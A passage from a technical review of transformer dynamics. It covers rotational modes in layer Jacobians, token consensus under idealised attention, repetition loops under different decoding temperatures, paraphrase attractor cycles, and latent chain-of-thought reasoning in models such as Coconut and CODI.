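The finding that about 98 per cent of a layer's multipliers come in complex pairs is from *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, by the same two researchers. The paper covers Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers also publish intermediate training checkpoints. For each layer, Fernando and Guitchounts computed 1,000 Jacobians, one per text sample, averaged them and took the eigenvalues of the average. They conclude that trained transformers work through "coupled rotational modes at every depth".

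The percentage is much less informative than it looks, because a matrix filled with random numbers has nearly the same one. Edelman, Kostlan and Shub (1994), in *How many eigenvalues of a random matrix are real?*, considered an n × n matrix whose entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. They proved that the expected number of real eigenvalues grows like √(2n/π). With the next term of the series, it is approximately

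√(2n/π) + 1/2

For n = 10 the expected number of real eigenvalues is about 2.9, so most are complex. It is about 52 at the width of Llama and OLMo, n = 4,096, and 41 at Gemma's width of 2,560, which leaves 98.7 and 98.4 per cent of eigenvalues in complex pairs, respectively. Most are complex because the eigenvalues of a large random matrix spread over a disc, and the real axis is just a line through it. Numerical experiments by Edelman and colleagues suggest that the result doesn't depend on the entries being normally distributed. The skip connection doesn't affect it either, since adding I to a matrix adds 1 to every eigenvalue and leaves the imaginary parts unchanged.

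A trained Jacobian is not a random matrix, and its rotations may well do something useful. The share of complex eigenvalue pairs is not evidence that they do, because only a layer with special structure, such as a symmetric Jacobian, would have had a strikingly different share.

The count also doesn't measure how far each pair turns per layer. Fernando and Guitchounts counted an eigenvalue as complex if its imaginary part exceeded one millionth. Pairs at 1 ± 0.01i and 1 ± 0.00001i both exceed this threshold, but the first would need about 628 identical layers to complete one turn, and the second about 628,000.

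A further limitation is that they computed the Jacobians by running each layer on the last token alone, so attention had no other tokens to act on. The multipliers therefore describe how a layer transforms one token's vector in isolation, and leave out any rotation that arises when tokens influence one another.

A different method finds less rotation, at least for images. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* discusses work by Jacobs and colleagues, who fitted a single linear rule to the averaged states at successive depths of a large vision transformer. The rule's eigenvalues lay near the positive real axis and inside the unit circle, which means decay with hardly any rotation. This is compatible with the Jacobian result, because the fitted rule describes how typical states move through the layers, while a Jacobian describes how small disturbances to those states would move.

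### What training changes

The same data do show an effect of training on the difference between early and late layers. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most with the 64 output directions in which the amplified disturbances emerge. Their measure, self-alignment, is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 64/4,096, or 0.016, if they are unrelated.

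| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

In the untrained OLMo, which has the same architecture but random weights, every layer after the first is nearly symmetric. The multipliers of these layers cluster tightly around 1, so they produce little rotation no matter how many are complex. Training lowers the alignment, mostly in the early and middle layers. The late layers look symmetric largely because the skip connection dominates there. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity, Llama's alignment stayed below about 0.2 at every depth.

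They describe the early layers as near-pure rotators. The term can mislead because their measure, self-alignment, doesn't detect the kind of rotation that an oscillation needs. For example, a layer that turns disturbances within fixed planes, and stretches some planes more than others, keeps each disturbance in its original plane. Its self-alignment is therefore 1, the same as for a symmetric layer. A low value means that the layer reads from one set of directions and writes to another. A rule that copies x into y does this without turning anything in a circle. So training makes the early layers move information into new directions, which is different from making them cycle.

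### Why the turns do not add up to an orbit

The multipliers of the individual layers don't determine what the stack does. If one layer turns a plane by 30 degrees and the next turns it back, both have complex multipliers, but together they produce no rotation. Layers with real multipliers can also combine to produce a rotation. A reflection has the multipliers 1 and −1, but two reflections in lines 15 degrees apart rotate the plane by 30 degrees.

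Rotations can accumulate only if successive layers act on the same directions in a coordinated way, and there is little sign that they do. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* also compares the leading output directions of each layer with the leading input directions of the next. The overlap is 0.016 in Llama, exactly what unrelated directions would give, and 0.032 in trained OLMo. For the learned part R of OLMo's middle layers, it is somewhat higher, between 0.09 and 0.15 out of a maximum of 1. The comparison covers only 64 directions per layer, so it could miss steady rotation in a weakly amplified plane.

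The product of all the layers' Jacobians describes how a disturbance changes between the bottom of the network and the top. In Llama, this product has an effective rank of about 7, meaning that disturbances in 4,096 directions end up concentrated in roughly seven. In Gemma, which has 42 layers, the effective rank is about 6. In the untrained OLMo it is 326, so training creates most of this concentration.

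Fernando and Guitchounts then altered the Jacobians, keeping every layer's multipliers, and hence their angles, but removing the interactions that let one direction feed into another. The effective rank for Llama rose from 7 to 45. Since the multipliers did not change, they can't be what determines what happens to a disturbance over 32 layers.

*The Product of m real N×N Ginibre matrices* (Akemann and Byun, 2022) shows that the product of m independent random N×N matrices has about √(2mN/π) real eigenvalues when m is small compared with N. For 32 matrices of Llama's width, that is roughly 290, or 7 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for a single matrix. If m grows without limit while N stays fixed, all the eigenvalues become real. The two eigenvalues in a complex pair have the same size, but a long product stretches different directions at different rates, so its eigenvalues come to differ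 in size. These matrices have no skip connection, so the figures don't apply to transformers, but the result shows that multiplying matrices can remove rotation that each one has on its own.

Even perfect coordination would not produce a limit cycle, because each layer has its own weights and the stack ends after 32 or 42 layers. Layer 6 may change a state that layer 5 leaves unchanged, so there is no fixed point to circle around.

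### Idealised attention stacked without end

Mathematicians remove both obstacles by studying a simplified transformer that applies the same layer for ever. Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, uses the rule

x_i′ = (x_i + ηV Σ_j a_ij x_j) / ‖x_i + ηV Σ_j a_ij x_j‖

Here x_i is the vector of token i, the a_ij are the attention weights, V is the value matrix and η is the step size. Dividing by the length keeps every token on a sphere and stands in for layer normalisation. The equation leaves out the feedforward part.

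The usual outcome is consensus, in which all tokens become the same vector. Altafini assumes that V is symmetric and that its largest eigenvalue is positive and occurs only once. If the steps are also small enough, the only stable consensus is along that eigenvalue's eigenvector. Almost every starting point leads there when attention is uniform, but with ordinary attention a split into two groups at opposite points of the sphere can sometimes also be stable.

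This eigenvector dominates because its eigenvalue is the most positive, even if a negative eigenvalue has a larger magnitude. Once the tokens agree, averaging them changes nothing, and each layer multiplies the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 + ηλ before restoring the vector's length. If η is 0.1, a component with λ = 2 is multiplied by 1.2, while one with λ = −3 is multiplied by 0.7.

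Other proofs reach similar conclusions. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) credits Geshkovski and colleagues with showing that tokens cluster around limits that depend on their starting values. For causal attention, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) cites a proof by Karagodin and colleagues that all tokens converge to the first one if V is the identity. With this V, the first token never moves because it attends only to itself.

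In *Consensus is all you get*, Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada (2025) let the query and key matrices change with depth, which makes their model closer to a real transformer. For full attention, they prove that the tokens converge to consensus if they all start within one hemisphere. They also extended the depth of two trained models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B, by feeding the last layer's output back into the first. With 100 random prompts of 200 tokens each, the tokens collapsed towards a single direction, with or without the feedforward layers.

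Rodríguez Abella and colleagues measured how far the other tokens' directions differ from the first token's. This difference falls to zero when all the tokens point the same way, even if their shared direction keeps changing from layer to layer. A value of zero therefore does not show that deep attention comes to rest.

A related gap in the proofs is that they assume V is the identity or at least symmetric. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, so it can't make a group of tokens rotate. If V is instead the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and all tokens agree, the attention weights drop out because they sum to 1. With η = 0.1, each layer then rotates the whole group by about 5.2 degrees. The tokens stay in perfect consensus and complete a full rotation about every 69 layers, for as long as the stack continues.

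### Value matrices that keep the tokens moving

*On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers* (Li, Maranzatto and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the dynamics for several families of non-symmetric matrices under strong simplifications. Attention is linear, meaning that a token's weight is proportional to its score rather than to the score's exponential. Depth is continuous, the number of tokens is infinite, and each token is a point on a circle. The equations then resemble the Kuramoto model, a standard description of how coupled oscillators synchronize.

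They track two quantities. The first, ρ, is 1 when all tokens sit at one point or at two opposite points, and 0 when they are evenly spread. The second, φ, gives the direction of the clusters, measured as twice the angle so that opposite points count as the same. If V has the rows (v₁₁, v₁₂) and (−v₁₂, v₁₁), with v₁₁ positive and v₁₂ not zero, and the query and key matrices combine to the identity, then

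dρ/dt = (v₁₁/2)(1 − ρ²)ρ  and  |dφ/dt| = (|v₁₂|/2)(ρ² + 3)

The first equation makes ρ rise to 1 from any starting value above 0, so clusters form, and form again if scattered. The second keeps the speed of φ at or above 3|v₁₂|/2, so the clusters never stop turning. This is a self-sustained oscillation. Normalisation fixes the tokens' distance from the origin, attention gathers them, and the value matrix turns them. A push along the circle shifts the phase permanently, as it would in a pendulum clock.

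In a second family, the rows of V are (v₁₁, v₁₂) and (−v₁₂, −v₁₁), with both numbers positive. If v₁₁ is smaller than v₁₂, the tokens neither gather nor settle, and ρ and φ trace a closed loop that depends on their starting values. Li and colleagues call this a stable limit cycle in a figure caption, but their theorem suggests that it is not one. After a change of time scale, the system conserves a quantity, as a frictionless pendulum conserves energy. A disturbance that changes this quantity moves the state to a neighbouring loop, and nothing brings it back. Replacing continuous depth with separate layers adds a small disturbance at every step, so these loops are not guaranteed to survive in an actual stack.

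If v₁₁ is at least as large as v₁₂, the tokens settle at two opposite points. The boundary lies at v₁₁ = v₁₂ because the eigenvalues of V, ±√(v₁₁² − v₁₂²), are imaginary below it and real above it. In the first family, the eigenvalues are v₁₁ ± iv₁₂. They are always complex, and their positive real part gathers the tokens.

Simulations suggest that these motions require neither two dimensions nor linear attention. Li and colleagues placed 200 tokens on a sphere in 100 dimensions and built V from 50 identical copies of each two-dimensional block. Both kinds of motion reappeared with linear attention and with ordinary exponential attention, which differed mainly in gathering the tokens of the first family at one point instead of two. Identical blocks are a special choice, however. The cycle is less robust than its two-dimensional version because these blocks favour no plane over another, so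 a disturbance that shifts a rotating cluster's weight from one plane to another would persist.

Real language models break most of the assumptions. They include feedforward layers, encode position and mask later tokens, and their input is a finite text rather than a distribution from the assumed family. Li and colleagues prove that their results still hold for small departures from that family, but only in some of the cases where the tokens settle, and not in those where they keep moving. The most important assumption is that every layer has the same weights. When V changes from layer to layer, one layer may turn the cluster forwards and the next may turn it back or pull it towards a different direction.

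Altafini ran the trained attention weights of ALBERT, a language model that shares its weights across layers, through the simplified rule with several heads. The tokens converged to a fixed consensus along the eigenvector that the theory predicts, and did not rotate. So a trained attention layer can lack the kind of rotation that Li and colleagues describe even when the set-up allows it. But this was only one model, and Altafini left out its feedforward layers, which could either start or stop a rotation.

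## Feeding generated tokens back: repetition loops

An ordinary transformer's output can return to its lowest layer only through the generated text, and the number of layers doesn't limit how long a cycle through the text can last. The familiar example is a model that keeps repeating the same sentence. In one loop that Farid recorded, GPT-2 small keeps writing "He was a man of great wealth and power."

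Farid expresses generation as a map from one context to the next:

y ~ softmax(z(s)/T),  s′ = (s, y)

Here s is the context, z(s) is the list of logits (the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary), and y is the token that the sampler draws from the resulting probabilities. The new context s′ is s with y added at the end. Raising the temperature T makes the choice more random by bringing the probabilities closer together, and as T falls to zero the rule becomes greedy decoding.

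### Why a fixed window forces a cycle

Suppose the model receives only the last W tokens at each step and recomputes everything from them. Under greedy decoding, this window determines the next token and therefore the next window. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) uses a similar map, in which a window of hidden vectors drops its oldest member whenever a new one arrives.

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^W possible windows, so at least two of the first V^W + 1 windows, counting the starting one, must be identical. Call them windows i and j. Identical windows have identical successors, so window i + 1 equals window j + 1, and so on indefinitely. The text therefore repeats every j − i tokens, and it first returns to an earlier window within V^W steps.

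The proof depends on the recomputation because cache entries kept from when older tokens were still in the window would contain information about tokens now outside it. Two identical windows could then be followed by different tokens.

The guarantee that output eventually repeats is of almost no use for real models, because repetition can take as many steps as there are possible windows. With two tokens and a window of two, for example, a rule that writes b after aa and ab, and a after bb and ba, produces aabbaabb… and visits all four windows before it repeats. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, which makes about 10^4,814 windows. A rule chosen at random typically repeats after roughly the square root of the number of windows, which here is about 10^2,407 steps. Actual loops appear within a few hundred tokens, so the finite number of windows does not explain them, and something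 in the trained model must make repetition more likely.

If the context grows instead of sliding, eventual repetition is no longer guaranteed, because no state ever returns. For example, a deterministic rule that uses the whole text can produce ababbabbb…, with one more b in each group. This sequence has only two tokens but never becomes periodic. In practice, the text eventually reaches the model's maximum length, and the software then either stops generating or starts to slide the window.

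### Traps that sampling can leave

Sampling turns a cycle into a trap with exits. Take a model with three tokens, a, b and c. After a, the logit of b is 2 and the other two are 0. After b, the logit of a is 2 and the other two are 0. Greedy decoding writes abab… for ever. At temperature T, the chance of continuing the pattern at each step is

1/(1 + 2e^(−2/T))

At T = 1 this is 0.787, so the text leaves the loop in 38 per cent of the two-token cycles. At T = 0.5 it leaves in 6.9 per cent of them, and at T = 0.25 in 0.13 per cent, or about once in 750 cycles.

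In a real model, each completed cycle tends to make the next one more likely. Suppose the logit of the expected token rises by 1 with every cycle, from 2 to 3 to 4. At T = 1, the chance of leaving the loop then falls from 38 per cent in the first cycle to 17 in the second and 7 in the third. Although leaving remains possible at every step, the chance falls so quickly that about 46 per cent of texts never leave.

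### How loops start and strengthen

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trace loops to errors in what a model has learned. They tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4 per cent. If the smaller model had learned to match the larger one's probabilities perfectly, it would have looped just as rarely.

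A small artificial task shows how such an error can produce a cycle. Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer on walks through a graph in which a start node leads to a root with five branches, only one of which ends at the goal. The training walks took the next step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. A network that cannot tell which branch is correct gives each one a probability of 0.14, a fifth of 0.7. Jumping back, at 0.3, is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding alternates between the start and the root. The trained transformer behaved similarly and reached the goal in 5.5 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice of branch.

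Loops also arose in a second version of the task, where nothing was hard to learn and every branch was an equally good next step. The network still gave some branches slightly higher probability than others, and at 80 per cent of successive visits to the root, the most probable branch was the same as on the previous visit. Greedy decoding turned this small difference into repeated trips down the same branch.

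Once a loop starts, the repeated text strengthens it. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, gave eleven open models sentences repeated up to 200 times and measured the odds each model assigned to the next token of the repetition. The odds climbed steeply over the first few copies. After 200 copies, the median odds ranged from about 400 to 1 in Llama 3.2 3B to about 66 million to 1 in Gemma 2 9B. Researchers usually attribute this copying to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

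A small amount of repetition in the training data may be enough to cause this. Pipis and colleagues trained a network on data in which one example in a thousand was an endless walk between start and root. The network's probability of jumping back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

### Leaving a loop

Farid measured how hard loops are to leave in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, an open model of similar size. Each model continued 40 short, neutral sentence openings for 320 tokens under greedy decoding. For each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop, with a median period of 23 tokens in GPT-2 and 22 in Pythia.

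As long as a text stays in its loop, the context at every step is known in advance. The logits stored during one greedy run therefore give the exact chance of leaving at any temperature. Let Δ be the smallest gap during a cycle between the logit of the loop's next token and the logit of a rival, and let m be the number of exits with that gap. At low temperatures the chance of leaving during one cycle is approximately

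r = m e^(−Δ/T)

In the example with three tokens, Δ is 2, and m is 4 because each of the two steps has two exits. The rates of chemical reactions depend on temperature in the same way, with an energy barrier in place of the logit gap. Farid estimated the barrier from how the escape probability changed with temperature, and the estimate was typically within 7 per cent of the measured gap. This agreement confirms the calculation but is not a discovery about language models, since the formula follows from the definition of the softmax.

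The growth of the barrier is an empirical finding. In GPT-2, the median gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. A curve that levels off fitted 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of 37 Pythia loops better than a straight line or a logarithm did. The median final level was 4.2 for GPT-2 and 3.6 for Pythia.

Whether the barrier levels off decides whether a loop can last for ever. With a barrier that rises by a fixed amount per cycle, some texts never leave, whatever the temperature. A barrier that rises with the logarithm of the number of cycles produces a threshold: some texts stay for ever below a certain temperature, and all of them leave above it. If the barrier levels off, every text leaves eventually, but "eventually" can be far beyond the end of the generation. The chance of surviving N cycles is then about e^(−Nr), which equals one half at

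T = Δ / ln(mN/ln 2)

The temperature needed to escape thus falls as 1/ln N. In the example, a 50% chance of escape requires a temperature of 0.49 within 10 cycles and 0.23 within 1,000. The median temperature for GPT-2's loops fell from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles, and for Pythia's loops it fell from 0.62 to 0.37. The formula fits this decline closely, but only if Δ is set to 7.0 for GPT-2 and 9.0 for Pythia, well above the measured gaps. At these temperatures, many rivals contribute to the escape, not just the closest one.

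The figures for long horizons also depend on Farid's assumption that the chance of leaving the loop stays the same after the last recorded cycle. A run of 320 tokens has room for only about a dozen cycles of typical length. Most of the curves that Chen and Wang followed over 200 repetitions kept rising slowly. Logits cannot grow without limit, so the barrier must eventually level off, but it may do so later and higher than the short runs suggest.

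Larger models have higher barriers. Farid compared four sizes of Pythia that had learned from the same data in the same order:

| Model | Median final barrier | Temperature for even odds, 16 cycles | Temperature for even odds, 256 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 3.0 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.6 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.8 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

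Larger models don't necessarily fall into loops more often. Under greedy decoding, all four sizes looped on 33 to 37 of the 40 prompts. Among the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested, larger size seemed to reduce looping. At low temperature, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 per cent of responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37 per cent.

Many systems also discard improbable tokens before sampling, including those that would break the loop. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p. Chen and Wang prove that, for p above one half, the loop's next token is the only one left exactly when its own probability reaches p. With p = 0.9, this was true at every position in the last ten repetitions for between 71 and 100 per cent of the repeated texts, depending on the model.

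Without such truncation, the model always has some chance of leaving a loop, but that chance may be too small to matter. At a temperature of 0.6 and without truncation, Qwen3-4B looped until it reached the length limit in 53 of 360 attempts at structured output such as tables and lists. With its default settings, which include truncation, it did so in 59.

### Why changing the temperature does not repair the text

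GPT-2 repeats itself at low temperatures and writes nonsense at high ones. Farid counted a text as coherent if it was neither much more repetitive than human writing nor much harder for a second language model to predict. By this measure, 82 per cent of GPT-2's texts were coherent at a temperature of 0.8, but fewer than 25 per cent at 0.6 or 0.9.

Farid then tried three controllers that adjust the sampling while the model writes, and none of them clearly improved on a fixed temperature of 0.8:

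- The simplest controller raised the temperature whenever it detected a loop and lowered it again afterwards. With a normal temperature of 0.3, it cut the share of texts that ended in a loop from 68 to 6 per cent, but 94 per cent of the texts remained repetitive.
- Another controller deleted the text back to the start of the loop, banned the token that had begun it and sampled again. At a temperature of 0.5 this removed every exact loop, yet 91 per cent of the texts remained repetitive.
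- A feedback controller changed the temperature after every token, according to how repetitive and how surprising the last 32 tokens were. Its share of coherent texts ranged from 21 to 83 per cent.

Farid's explanation is that the trap is stored in the context, while the controllers act on the noise. This fits the first and third controllers better than the second, which changes the context by deleting the loop. But the second controller leaves in place the text that led to the loop, and the model apparently falls into other repetitions.

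Repetition penalties have a similar weakness. *DRY*, a widely used penalty, makes a token less probable if it would extend a passage that already occurred. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports that at temperature 1, DRY cut the share of long texts with loops from 95–100 per cent to 27–38 per cent, but the judged quality of the texts changed by at most 0.2 points. *LoopGuard* (2026) instead intervenes in the key–value cache, which is closer to where Farid locates the problem.

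### Cycles between whole texts

A slower kind of cycle appears when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences, then paraphrase the results, and so on for 15 rounds. Each prompt contained only the latest paraphrase and the instructions, so the context did not grow from round to round and an earlier state could return.

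The paraphrases soon alternated between two groups of similar wordings. To measure this, Wang and colleagues took the edit distance between each paraphrase and the one two rounds earlier, as a fraction of the text's length, and subtracted the average from 1. The score was 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B.

A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone does not establish a cycle. A test that used longer passages and prompted the model to vary grammar and syntax provides better evidence. Paraphrases two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, whereas a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68.

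The alternation survived moderate disturbances. When Wang and colleagues replaced words with synonyms in 5 per cent of the text after every round, the score fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. Swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Higher temperatures made the paraphrases differ more but did not break the pattern until the text became nonsense. In these respects the alternation resembles an attracting cycle, although the wordings return only approximately and 15 rounds allow at most seven full periods.

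The length of the cycle depends on what the model's input contains. When the input also included the previous paraphrase and the model had to write something different from both texts, the period rose from two to three. Polishing a text, clarifying it and translating it back and forth also produced cycles of two. In translation, the instructions cause the change of language, so only the return to the same wording comes from the models.

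### Reasoning models that go in circles

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) assembled 700 problems that tend to make reasoning models loop, such as long divisions and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62 per cent of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, with their reasoning modes switched on, looped on about 5 per cent. Unlike Pipis and colleagues, they found no significant link between looping and model size. Some loops repeated digits and others repeated statements. Statement loops were much more common in reasoning models than in other language models.

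In the statement loops, the model's activations seemed to cycle before the text did. Duan and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. The sequence of clusters became periodic while the wording was still changing. But the text in that phase was already cycling through much the same meanings in different words. That is enough to make the clusters periodic, even without an internal rhythm driving the text.

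A model can also circle in this way without repeating itself exactly. Farid gave 18 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-0.6B at a temperature of 0.2, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. In 13 cases the model reached the limit after repeatedly returning to the same step in slightly different words. None of the texts contained an exact loop. At the recommended temperature of 0.6, the share of correct answers rose from 28 to 61 per cent.

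### Holding the text fixed

During an exact loop, the activations repeat closely but not perfectly. Farid compared the final hidden state at each token with the one a period earlier. In GPT-2 the median difference, relative to the length of the vectors, fell from 51 per cent in the first cycle to 1.3 per cent in the twelfth. In Pythia it fell from 6 to 0.8 per cent. It then stayed near 1 per cent, because every cycle adds to the context and the states keep drifting.

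Duan and colleagues found that the activations of the same token in successive cycles reached a cosine similarity of nearly 1 in a model with 14 billion parameters. Cosine similarity is insensitive to small differences, since two vectors of equal length that differ by 1 per cent have a similarity of 0.99995. Duan and colleagues also report that the distance between the vectors fell almost to zero, which is stronger evidence that the activations were nearly identical.

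Any network that reads repeating text could show repeating activations, whether or not it can oscillate on its own. Feeding the model fixed text in place of its own output can distinguish these cases, but not if the fixed text is the loop itself, as with Chen and Wang's repeated sentences. The activations are then the same as if the model had written the text.

A better experiment would let a loop become established and then replace the fed-back tokens with something else, such as one repeated token. None of these studies reports the activations from such an experiment, but the architecture makes a lasting rhythm unlikely. An attention head that always looked 23 tokens back could replay the last cycle of a 23-token loop for 23 steps. A head in the next layer could repeat that output for another 23 steps, and so on through the layers, so the echo would last at most as many cycles as the model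 has layers. Attention might read the old text for longer by using the position signal to find its place, but the rhythm would then come from the software's count of the tokens.

Switching networks provides more direct evidence. Pipis and colleagues took the text that OpenThinker3-1.5B had written just before it entered a loop and had QwQ-32B continue it under greedy decoding. The larger model made progress and did not loop, so the text alone does not produce the cycle. Wang and colleagues rotated among four models between rounds of paraphrasing, and the alternation continued. GPT-4o can influence Llama 3 8B only through the text it writes, so the text must have carried that cycle from one round to the next.

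Feedback can also be continuous. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), the model receives the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of one chosen token. With greedy decoding, a small disturbance doesn't affect the text if the most probable token stays the same. With the average, the disturbance carries over to the next input and can grow or shrink from step to step. Depending on the settings, the resulting motion is periodic, doubles its period or becomes chaotic, but it still depends on feeding the output back as input.

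A repetition loop is therefore an oscillation of the network, its text and the decoding rule together. Under greedy decoding, this combined system can sustain the oscillation without periodic input, and the loops often last until the software stops them. The network alone fails the test of fixed text because its next input comes from outside it.

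## Chain-of-thought and hidden states recorded during reasoning

In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model's generated text returns as input and carries intermediate results that later steps need, whereas the text fed back in a repetition loop carries only a rhythm that serves no purpose.

### Parity, one written bit at a time

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. One bit of state is enough to compute it. The state s starts at 0, and every 1 in the input flips it:

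s_t = s_{t−1} + x_t (mod 2)

In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to write out successive states one at a time, after the input and an end-of-input marker. For the input 1011, the states are 1, 1, 0 and 1.

At the step that produces the third state, the four input bits are at positions 1 to 4, the end marker is at position 5, and the first two states are at positions 6 and 7. The newest token is the second state, a 1 at position 7.

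1. The first attention layer finds the end marker and fetches its position, 5. The newest token's own value and position are already in the residual stream.
2. The first feedforward layer computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, the number of the input bit that comes next.
3. The second attention layer looks up position 3 and fetches the bit there, a 1.
4. The second feedforward layer adds this bit to the state 1, modulo 2, and gets 0. The network writes 0, which becomes the newest token.

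Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. They derived the circuit theoretically, then found it in trained networks with two layers and one attention head per layer. When a network generated parity states, its first layer attended almost entirely to the end marker and its second layer to the next input bit to be processed. This pattern hardly changed with the values of the bits.

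An experiment with copying suggests that a network computing parity relies on the state it last wrote rather than recounting all the ones at every step. Cabannes and colleagues first trained a network to copy its input, which requires no running state. They then retrained only the second feedforward layer on parity, and the network reached 100 per cent accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. The attention layers had learned only to fetch the next bit, so information about the earlier bits almost certainly came from the last written state.

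If the input is a row of ones, the written state alternates 1, 0, 1, 0. If an experimenter replaces one written 1 with a 0, every later state flips and the alternation continues out of phase, whereas a sign calculated from the position number would not change.

Writing a token also removes small errors, because the network writes exactly 0 or exactly 1 as long as the most probable token stays the same.

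The alternation depends on both the network and the text it writes. If the experimenter replaces every written state with a 0, the network predicts 1 at every step instead of alternating.

### Feeding back a vector in place of a token

A written token carries far less information than the vector from which the model chose it. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that lets GPT-2 skip choosing a token. Instead, the model uses the top layer's vector at the newest position, after the final normalisation, directly as the input embedding for the next position. Hao and colleagues call each of these 768-number vectors a continuous thought.

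This connection lets information pass from the network's top layer back to its bottom layer without going through text. With n continuous thoughts, the longest path through a 12-layer model has 12(n + 1) layers, so the model's depth no longer limits how long an oscillation could last.

In practice the loop is short. Hao and colleagues ran it for six continuous thoughts on both school mathematics problems and logic puzzles, then switched the model back to text. On the mathematics problems, it answered 34.1 per cent correctly, compared with 16.5 per cent for a model trained to answer immediately and 42.9 per cent for one that wrote out its reasoning. On their puzzles about chains of logical relations, it answered 97.0 per cent correctly, compared with 77.5 per cent for written reasoning.

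Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the loop as

h_t = F(x; e_1, …, e_t),  e_{t+1} = g(h_t)

Here x is the question, h_t is the newest top-layer vector, e_1 to e_t are the vectors fed back so far, and g either leaves h_t unchanged or applies a learned function. The next vector depends on all the earlier ones, whose effects remain in the key–value cache, so a vector that returned to an earlier value could still be followed by a different one. GPT-2 also adds a new position vector at each step. Fixed points and multipliers therefore describe this loop only loosely.

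CODI, a successor, learns from a version of itself that writes out its reasoning. Training makes the two versions' hidden states match where the answer begins. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes two further variants. Soft Thinking feeds back a probability-weighted average of token embeddings. In SoftCoT, a separate assistant model supplies the vectors, so they are not fed back from the main model's own output.

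*Scratchpad Thinking* gives the clearest report of a rhythm in such a loop. It reports that CODI's even-numbered steps store numbers and its odd-numbered steps carry out the operations on them. This alternation has a period of two steps, so six steps contain three cycles.

Aswal and colleagues checked whether such an alternation depends on CODI's training. They decoded the vectors into tokens and compared these with the correct intermediate results. Coconut and a GPT-2 model trained only on ordinary written reasoning showed a similar alternation, although the strength and phase differed. The pattern may therefore come from training on written reasoning or from the decoding method.

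The vectors themselves matter for some tasks. When Aswal and colleagues removed them, Coconut's arithmetic accuracy fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent and CODI's from 41.8 to 25.6 per cent. Removing them made almost no difference to either model on the logic puzzles.

Latent reasoning models also do not simply pass one state from each step to the next. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports experiments that changed one step at a time in Coconut and CODI. Some steps mattered far more than others, and information could skip steps. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) tested CODI on calculations in which every result depends on the previous one. CODI formed the intermediate results when there were two or three operations, but relied on shortcuts in longer chains.

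Six steps are also too few to tell a sustained alternation from a fading one. An experimenter could run the loop for hundreds of steps to find out, but the model would then be far outside its training conditions.

### A disturbance that waits for a different token

Jaca and colleagues studied how long a small disturbance survives while a model reasons in ordinary text. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer reasoning model, with greedy decoding. The prompts asked for long answers, such as a review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. For each prompt, they made tiny random changes to the embeddings and compared the resulting runs token by token. The changes were large enough to stand out from rounding errors but too small to alter the first token.

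About 90 per cent of the pairs went through the same two phases. At first, both runs produced identical tokens, and the disturbance was visible only in the hidden states, where the distance between the runs sometimes shrank. Then the runs produced different tokens. From that point, each run continued from a different text, and the distance rose sharply, then levelled off.

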